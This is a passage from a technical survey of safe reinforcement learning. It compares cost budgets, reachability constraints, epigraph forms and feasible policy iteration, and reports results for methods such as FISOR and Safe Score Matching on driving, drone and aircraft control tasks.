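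*Saute RL* (2022) develops the same idea without a reachability value. It adds the remaining budget to the state and imposes an infinite penalty when the budget is exceeded. The resulting problem still has an ordinary Bellman equation, so any algorithm with a critic applies to it. If training runs start with different budgets, one policy can learn to work within all of them. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes adjusting the starting budget automatically so that the policy breaks the constraint less often during training.

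### Which constraints imply which

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of safety constraint, and the remaining budget is what links many of them. When costs are discounted, it follows the rule

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Total cost stays within the budget exactly when the cost c_t at each step is at most η_t. Dividing by γ makes unused budget grow. With γ = 0.99, an unused budget of 1 grows to 2.7 after 100 steps and to just over 100 after 459. That covers a cost of 1 at every later step, which is why the car in the earlier example could stay in the forbidden zone forever.

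Wachi and colleagues use this rule to show that a limit on total cost is a special case of a limit on the cost at each step, if the per-step limit can vary over time. They prove one version for expected costs and another for constraints that must hold with probability 1.

A limit that depends only on time is not enough for this result. Suppose the budget is 1 over two steps, without a discount. One policy spends 1 and then 0, and another spends 0 and then 1. Both are within budget, so to admit both, the limit must be at least 1 at each step, but it would then also admit a policy that spends 1 twice. The limit at each step therefore has to depend on what the policy has already spent, which is also why the remaining budget has to be part of the state in Remark 3.7.

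*Chance constraints* limit the probability that a run contains any violation. This probability is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a policy that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run has at most a 5% chance of a violation. The reverse is false, because a policy that has a violation in 5% of runs averages 2 unsafe steps per run if each of those runs contains 40.

The table applies four constraints to two policies, without a discount.

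| Constraint | One run in ten has 10 unsafe steps, the rest have none | Every run has 1 unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 unsafe step on average | Met | Met |
| At most a 10% chance of any violation | Met | Broken |
| At most 1 unsafe step in every run | Broken | Met |
| No unsafe step in any run | Broken | Broken |

A policy that meets the reachability constraint in the last row also meets the other three constraints. A limit on every run implies the same limit on the average. But a chance constraint and a limit on every run do not imply each other, as the middle rows show.

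Wachi and colleagues note that requiring constraints to hold with probability 1 usually makes a policy safer but lowers its reward. They conclude that the choice of constraint should depend on how much safety the task requires.

### Where a budget is the better choice

An average budget is the right constraint when only the total matters. A delivery company's electricity bill depends on its drones' total consumption, so a long flight does no harm if other flights are short. Limiting every flight would rule out some useful deliveries for no benefit. Battery charge is different because one drone cannot use another's leftover charge, so the formulation in Remark 3.7 suits that case better.

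Budgets are also useful where chance makes some violations unavoidable. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a gust pushes a drone out of its permitted zone for one step, whatever the policy does. A 1,000-step flight then averages 0.1 unsafe steps, and 9.5% of flights include a violation. No starting state is feasible under a constraint that allows no violations, so that constraint does not help in choosing a policy. A policy can meet a budget that allows an average of 0.12 unsafe steps per flight, and meeting it guarantees that at most 12% of flights include a violation.

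Ganai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 survey that planning for the worst case can make a controller much too cautious, and that random environments need a probabilistic treatment. RESPO's REF is one such treatment. However, because λ never falls, the training settings determine how much risk the final policy accepts, whereas with a cost budget the designer chooses the tolerated risk directly.

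Cost budgets also have a practical advantage, because costs add up in the same way as rewards. Wachi and colleagues partly attribute the popularity of average budgets to this. If both have the same discount, the value of "reward minus λ times cost" is the reward value minus λ times the cost value, so one critic can learn the combination. V_h is a maximum, which does not combine with a sum in this way, so it needs its own critic. Most algorithms in the widely used open-source libraries limit total cost, either on average or in every run.

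### A reachability cost inside a budget

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* combines the two approaches. The task is to steer a car around an obstacle on a slippery road and return to the original lane. The constraint h covers both the distance to the obstacle and the car's stability, since a sharp turn that avoids a collision can still cause a skid.

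The method learns an approximation of V_h*, the safety value under the safest policy, before it trains the driving policy. The data came from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional test drivers, which the researchers expanded to about 4.4 million recorded steps by mirroring and shifting the runs. The learned value then determines the cost:

$$c(s) = \min\Big\{1,\; \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{V_h^*(s)}{\epsilon}\Big\}\Big\}$$

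The cost is zero inside the learned feasible set and rises to 1 outside it, at a rate set by the constant ε. It begins when the car can no longer avoid a violation, rather than at impact like an ordinary collision cost. The policy must keep its expected discounted cost within a budget of 1. A single multiplier enforces this budget and is updated by the controller that Stooke and colleagues designed to damp oscillations.

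A budget of 1 still permits some violations. If the learned value were exact, any positive cost would mean that the car was certain to hit the obstacle or become unstable, yet the budget allows ten early steps at a cost of 0.1 each. A budget of zero would allow no such steps, but no policy could meet it if the learned value wrongly classed a common starting state as unsafe.

The researchers trained three versions in simulation, each with ten random seeds. The first was the full method. The second based its cost on the current h instead of V_h*, so it did not look ahead. The third kept the reachability cost but used the plain multiplier update.

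| Version | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the target | Average steering angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 0.093 |
| Cost based on current h | 100% | 70% | 0.103 |
| Plain multiplier update | 100% | 90% | 0.115 |

To reach the target, the car had to get past the obstacle without leaving the road or turning too far from its direction of travel. The reachability cost made the larger difference here. With ten seeds, the gap between 90% and 100% could be due to one unlucky training run. All three versions avoided collisions, but the reward also penalized collisions, so this is not evidence for the constraint. None of the versions replaced the budget with a separate constraint at each state, so the experiment does not show which works better with a reachability cost.

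The researchers also tested the full method on a production car at about 15 m/s, with its electronic stability control switched off. They compared the method with a conventional system that plans a collision-free path and follows it with a model-based controller. Both avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy did so more smoothly.

| Peak value | Learned policy | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|
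| Sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Rate of turn | 15.5 degrees per second | 32.1 degrees per second |
| Steering angle | 4.96 degrees | 11.25 degrees |

The learned policy also stayed slightly farther from the obstacle and kept a much wider stability margin. These figures come from a single comparison with a stationary obstacle, so they show that the policy can work on a real car but not how often it would fail.

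## Methods that keep the reachability constraint without a multiplier

Zhang and colleagues' ALaM keeps the multiplier network but changes how it learns. Other researchers have dropped the multiplier but kept RCRL's goal, which is to earn reward safely where safety is possible and minimize the worst violation elsewhere. Some use the safety critic to switch between these two aims, some combine reward and safety in one value function, and others alternate between enlarging the feasible set and improving the policy inside it.

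### A switch between reward and recovery

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FISOR, an *offline* method. It learns from a fixed record of past runs, such as recorded drives, without interacting with the environment.

FISOR first learns the optimal safety value V_h* from the record. The safety Bellman equation needs the safest action in each state, but a critic's estimates are unreliable for actions that the record does not contain. FISOR therefore fits V_h to the lower values of Q_h among the recorded actions, using a lopsided squared error:

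$$L(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}_{u>0}|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)$$

With τ = 0.9, the setting in the experiments, an action with a Q_h below V_h is weighted nine times as heavily as one above it. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state have a Q_h of −0.4 and the other half +0.6. The fitted V_h is then −0.3, close to the true minimum of −0.4, so the state is classified as feasible. If only a tenth of the recorded actions are safe, V_h is +0.1 and the state is classified as infeasible.

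FISOR therefore finds the largest feasible set that the recorded data support, which may be smaller than the true one. If no recorded driver braked harder than 2.5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from an obstacle, counts as infeasible, although full braking would stop it in 40 metres.

The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with a weight on each:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\, w(s,a), \qquad w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)}\,\mathbb{1}_{Q_h^*(s,a)\le 0} & \text{if } V_h^*(s)\le 0 \\ e^{-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h^*(s) > 0 \end{cases}$$

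Here π_β is the policy that produced the record, A_r and A_h are the advantages for reward and for the safety value, and α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the weights depend on these advantages. In a feasible state, an unsafe action gets zero weight, however high its reward. In an infeasible state, reward has no influence, and actions with a smaller worst violation get more weight.

This removes the feedback between policy, critics and multiplier, which Zheng and colleagues blame for RCRL's unstable training. But FISOR learns the reward advantages without regard to safety, so it can choose the wrong action. Suppose a car can safely turn left or right at a junction. On the left road, dangerous overtaking gets a reward of 30 and safe driving gets 10. On the right road, safe driving gets 20. If the training data include the overtaking, the left turn has the higher advantage. The safety test then blocks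 the overtaking, so the car gets 10 instead of 20. Lemma 1 in the paper, which states that the separate steps achieve the joint objective, is therefore not true in general.

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from DSRL, a standard collection of offline safety tasks, with three training runs per task. One of the six alternatives, BCQ-Lag, uses a single Lagrange multiplier. In the table, a cost of 1 equals the limit.

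| Collection | FISOR reward | FISOR cost | BCQ-Lag reward | BCQ-Lag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 11.38 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 10.63 |
| MetaDrive driving simulator (9 tasks) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 7.48 |

FISOR stayed within the cost limit on every task, and BCQ-Lag on none. The next-safest method met the limit on 13 tasks but earned almost no reward on them. FISOR still violated the safety constraint sometimes. On one Safety-Gymnasium box-pushing task, its cost was 0.89 times the limit of 10, or about 9 per episode. The comparison did not include RCRL or RESPO, which learn online.

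In an ablation of FISOR on eight tasks, Zheng and colleagues used the cost value V_c instead of V_h to identify the feasible set, and reward fell on all eight. The RESPO team found that V_c worked better, but the two methods use the value differently. FISOR uses it to classify states as safe or unsafe, and because V_c is never below zero, any small positive error makes a safe state look infeasible. RESPO uses V_c as a penalty, so a small error does little harm.

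Another ablation gave infeasible states no weight in training. Across six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the range of costs rose from 0.26–0.89 to 0.86–6.53. This shows that a policy needs some training in infeasible states, but not that minimizing V_h is the best objective there.

### Safe actions in separate clusters

Safe Score Matching (SSM), the 2026 method by Li and colleagues, uses the same switch but learns online. Its policy is a *diffusion policy*, as is FISOR's. Such a policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action through a series of small corrections, five in SSM. During training, the corrections learn to follow this direction:

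$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} \alpha_r\,\nabla_a Q_r(s,a) & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)\le 0 \\ -\beta\,\nabla_a Q_h(s,a) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0 \end{cases}$$

Q_r is the reward critic, and α_r and β are fixed strengths. If the state is feasible but the action is not, the version for the drone and aircraft tasks moves the action towards a lower Q_h.

RCRL always adds the two gradients, weighted by λ(s). In the earlier rising-drone example, the actor kept adding thrust until the multiplier passed 4, whereas SSM reduces the thrust as soon as the critic predicts a violation. SSM also avoids FISOR's mistake at the junction because its reward critic evaluates the current policy, so the left road has a value of only 10 once that policy has stopped overtaking.

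Li and colleagues argue that the safe actions in a state can form separate clusters, which the Gaussian policies in RCRL and RESPO cannot represent. A Gaussian policy chooses an average action and adds bell-shaped noise. Suppose a car must steer by at least 0.3 to either side to miss an obstacle. A Gaussian policy with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 hits the obstacle 45% of the time. A diffusion policy can steer left in some runs and right in others.

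A Gaussian policy can also be safe by keeping its actions mostly to one side of the obstacle. With a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it hits the obstacle about 0.1% of the time. In a deterministic environment, one good action per state is enough for the best possible result, so the final policy does not need to cover both clusters. Covering both mainly helps during training, because a Gaussian policy that has settled on the left cannot move in small steps to a better route on the right without passing through unsafe actions.

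Li and colleagues trained both types of policy with an ordinary multiplier and a cost budget on a task where a car must reach goals and avoid hazards. This separates the effect of the policy type from that of the switch.

| Policy | Safety method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Multiplier, budget 5 | 30.89 | 8.25 |
| Diffusion | Multiplier, budget 5 | 36.25 | 1.58 |
| Gaussian | Multiplier, budget 0 | 29.01 | 5.67 |
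| Diffusion | Multiplier, budget 0 | 36.34 | 1.27 |
| Diffusion | SSM's switch | 36.10 | 1.00 |

Replacing the multiplier made a small difference, much smaller than changing the policy type did. On this task at least, most of SSM's advantage over older methods comes from the diffusion policy. FISOR also seems to depend on its diffusion policy, since its cost exceeded the limit on five of six tasks when it used a Gaussian policy instead.

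### Safe Score Matching against RCRL and RESPO

Li and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. They trained each method five times on the two speed-limit tasks mentioned earlier. Cost is the average number of steps above the speed limit per 1,000-step episode.

| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
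| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| RCRL (the off-policy version, RAC) | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| CAL, a multiplier with a cost budget | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD, a multiplier with a diffusion policy | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |

SSM had the lowest cost on both tasks. RESPO came closest on HalfCheetah, but it trained for ten million steps, while the other methods trained for one million. At one million steps, its reward there was only 447. CAL and ALGD had a budget of 25 violations, so a cost somewhat below 25 was within their limit.

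RCRL's HalfCheetah cost comes mostly from its two failed runs, in which Li and colleagues found that the learned multiplier had fallen to about zero. SSM cannot fail this way because it has no multiplier. But Li and colleagues also adapted SSM to these tasks, using a different training target for the diffusion policy and, on HalfCheetah, a constant value of 0.5 for every violation. They tuned RCRL too, because its published settings are meant for three million steps.

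On the two drone tasks and the F-16, they measured how often each method wrongly judges a state to be safe. The *false-safe rate* is the share of states judged safe from which the policy broke the rule:

$$\text{false-safe rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe states judged safe}}{\text{all states judged safe}}$$

SSM had the lowest rate on the three-dimensional drone and the F-16. Li and colleagues published the rates in a chart rather than a table. On the drone that flies a circle within a height band, RESPO did better than SSM on both measures, with a lower rate and more states judged safe, though SSM followed the circle most closely.

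SSM needed one million steps on the three-dimensional drone, compared with four million for RCRL and six million for RESPO. In a separate test on the drone with 500 starts, the standard version of SSM violated the constraint in 2.2% of episodes. These violations were avoidable, because a version that checked 32 candidate actions instead of 8 when estimating V_h had none from the same starts. However, that version finished about 40% farther from the target.

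### What the switch gives up

A switch depends heavily on the sign of the safety critic. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error never exceeds ε, SSM wrongly accepts a state only if its true V_h* is between 0 and ε. Moving the threshold from 0 to −ε would exclude those states, but ε is unknown in practice, and the experiments kept the threshold at 0. Critic error also affects RCRL's multiplier, but the multiplier changes gradually, while the switch can reverse the policy's goal at once.

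RCRL's critic also estimates the worst violation under the current policy, whereas FISOR and SSM estimate Q_h*, the worst violation if the safest policy takes over after the action. An action can therefore pass the test even if the current policy would violate the constraint afterwards. Safety depends on the switch working again at every later step.

SSM's recovery objective does not guarantee recovery either, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. As with RCRL, the safety critic gives a drone hovering above its height limit no incentive to descend. In RCRL, the reward might still lead the drone to descend, but SSM ignores the reward in that state.

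### Offline methods in 2026

FISOR's exponential weights amplify errors in the advantages. If the advantage is divided by 0.1 before it enters the exponential, an error of 0.5 multiplies a recorded action's weight by 148. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCAL, which avoids the exponential. FOCAL follows the gradient of the reward critic for feasible transitions and of the safety critic for infeasible ones, while staying close to the recorded actions. It met the cost limits on every DSRL task tested, with returns similar to or higher than those of other methods. It also produces an action in one pass rather than through several corrections.

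Following Zheng and colleagues, FOCAL sets h to −1 in safe states and +25 in unsafe ones. The large positive value also reduces the bias from discounting. With γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a crash counts as safe only if the crash is at least 325 steps away, compared with 69 steps if h were +1 in unsafe states.

An offline method cannot learn where danger begins if its data contain no violations, for example because a person stepped in just before each collision. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a cautious cost function from a description of the safety rule. A learned model of the environment then simulates runs that break the rule, and the safety critic learns from them. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this reduced violations for several existing offline algorithms. The result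 depends on a good description and on a simulation that is accurate near unvisited states.

### One value function for reward and safety

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the multiplier with a budget z for the cost of doing the task. This cost, written l(s) at each step, measures poor performance, such as distance from a target, and not harm. Their method finds the smallest budget with which the system can stay safe:

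$$\min_z\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde V(s,z)\le 0, \qquad \tilde V(s,z) = \min_\pi \max\Big\{\max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t),\; \sum_{t\ge 0} l(s_t) - z\Big\}$$

The value Ṽ is at most zero only if some policy both obeys the safety rule and stays within the budget. Optimization theorists call this the *epigraph form* of a constrained problem. It has its own recursion, in which each step spends part of the budget:

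$$\tilde V(s,z) = \min_a \max\big\{h(s),\; \tilde V(s',\, z - l(s))\big\}$$

The difference shows up at start A of the earlier two-start example, where RCRL's multiplier cycled forever. The task cost is 10 minus the return, so it is 0 for fast, 2 for moderate and 8 for slow. Each entry in the table is max(V_h, cost − z).

| Budget z | Fast | Moderate | Slow | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | Fast |
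| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | Moderate |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 3 | Moderate |
| 9 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Slow |

The smallest budget with a value of at most zero is 2, and it correctly selects the moderate choice. The method doesn't cycle, because it searches for a number instead of balancing two opposing updates. At the infeasible start B, no budget brings the value down to zero. Any budget above 8 selects the slow choice, which has the smaller violation.

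So and Fan argue mainly that their method is more stable than using a multiplier. A large multiplier λ can produce huge policy updates, and dividing the reward and constraint terms by 1 + λ prevents this but makes the reward term tiny. Their method subtracts the budget z instead. This changes which term is larger without changing the size of either gradient. They also object that a multiplier on a non-negative violation, such as RESPO's, can only rise.

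However, the policy and the value function need z as an additional input, and training must cover a range of budgets. If the method picks too large a budget, the policy becomes too cautious, as in the last row of the table. For a random policy, So and Fan define the value by averaging at each step, which can understate the average worst violation, just as RCRL's recursion does.

They tested their algorithm, EFPPO, on problems ranging from simple examples to an F-16 with 17 state dimensions. It was at least as safe as existing methods and reached a stable state from up to ten times as many starting states. Li and colleagues later ran EFPPO on their version of the F-16 task. Like RCRL, it stabilized the aircraft nearly as often as SSM but accepted more unsafe starting states.

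### Reaching a target and staying safe afterwards

Sharpless and others presented a related method at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method handles tasks with two objectives, such as reaching a target and always avoiding danger, by splitting their Bellman equations into simpler parts.

An ordinary *reach-avoid* task requires safety only until the system reaches its target. A car could cross the finish line at full speed and then hit a wall. To require lasting safety, let g(s) be at most zero inside the target, and count an arrival only if the car can stay safe from there:

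$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min\big\{\max\{g(s),\, V_h^*(s)\},\; \min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}$$

The calculation first finds V_h*, then solves a reach-avoid problem with V_h* built into the target. Suppose the braking car's target is 30 metres from the obstacle. Arriving at 15 m/s counts as reaching the target because V_h* there is −7.5, but arriving at 20 m/s does not because V_h* is +10.

In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in continuous time. It lets the value function of a later task serve as the final target of an earlier one, without approximation.

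Both objectives are worst-case or best-case values on the same trajectory, so a maximum can combine them without a multiplier. This form can require a drone to reach its landing pad safely, but it cannot minimize a total over the trajectory, such as the drone's energy use or its average distance from a path. RCRL, RESPO and the epigraph method can all optimize such totals.

### Alternating between the region and the policy

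A multiplier method can guarantee safety only at the end of training, if at all. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed to make every intermediate policy at least as safe as the one before. Each round evaluates the reward of the current policy π_k, finds the policy's feasible set, and then updates the policy differently inside and outside that set.

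A *feasibility function* F identifies the set. One of their examples is F(s) = γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This is the value that RESPO's REF network learns in a deterministic environment, and it is zero if no violation ever comes. The update is

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a\; r(s,a) + \gamma V^{\pi_k}(s') \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; F^{\pi_k}(s')\le 0 & \text{if } F^{\pi_k}(s)\le 0 \\ \arg\min_a\; F^{\pi_k}(s') & \text{if } F^{\pi_k}(s)> 0 \end{cases}$$

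Inside the feasible set, the new policy takes the most rewarding action that leads to another state in the set. Such an action always exists because the old policy's action also stays in the set. The new policy therefore never leaves, and the set cannot shrink. Outside the set, the new policy picks the action that avoids a violation or delays it longest. For example, a car whose policy never brakes would start to brake, since braking delays the crash, and the feasible set would grow to include states where the car has enough room to stop. Inside the enlarged set, the policy can then brake later to earn more reward.

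Yang, Zheng and colleagues prove that the feasible set never shrinks, that the value inside it never falls, and that both converge to the optimum at a geometric rate. This is a much stronger guarantee than the local optimum in the RCRL and RESPO theorems. The proof requires a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, exact evaluation of each policy, and a separate choice of action in each state.

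With neural networks, these guarantees no longer hold. A network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the program needs a threshold for F. With a threshold of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a crash in 230 steps counts as safe. The update inside the set is also a constrained problem. Checking every action solves it in the tabular case, but a network policy can only approximate the solution.

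Another drawback is that reward has no influence outside the current policy's feasible set, which may be tiny at first. Ganai and colleagues saw a similar effect, with reward falling close to zero when their REF tracked the current policy too quickly.

In experiments by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, feasible policy iteration had no constraint violations on low-dimensional tasks, and it had fewer violations and better rewards than existing methods on high-dimensional tasks. In the emergency-braking task from the 2024 tutorial by Yang and colleagues, the learned feasible sets were close to the largest feasible set.

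Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, tried to speed up the growth of the set by adding a goal. Their function is positive if the policy reaches the goal before any violation, negative if a violation comes first, and zero if neither happens:

$$F(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma^{N_g} & \text{if the goal comes first, after } N_g \text{ steps} \\ -\gamma^{N_c} & \text{if a violation comes first, after } N_c \text{ steps} \\ 0 & \text{if neither happens} \end{cases}$$

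The policy then searches only among states from which it can reach the goal safely. In a task where one car follows another at a fixed distance, a feasible region appeared after 5,000 iterations, compared with 75,000 for the original method. In a drone task, it appeared after 5,000 iterations instead of 150,000.

Qin and colleagues also compared both methods with SAC-Lagrangian, which has a single multiplier, on four Safety Gym tasks. Their method had almost no violations, while SAC-Lagrangian's cost either stayed above zero or fluctuated widely. They did not test RCRL or RESPO. The faster method needs a clear goal, so for tasks without one, such as keeping a set distance from another car, the designer has to construct one by hand.
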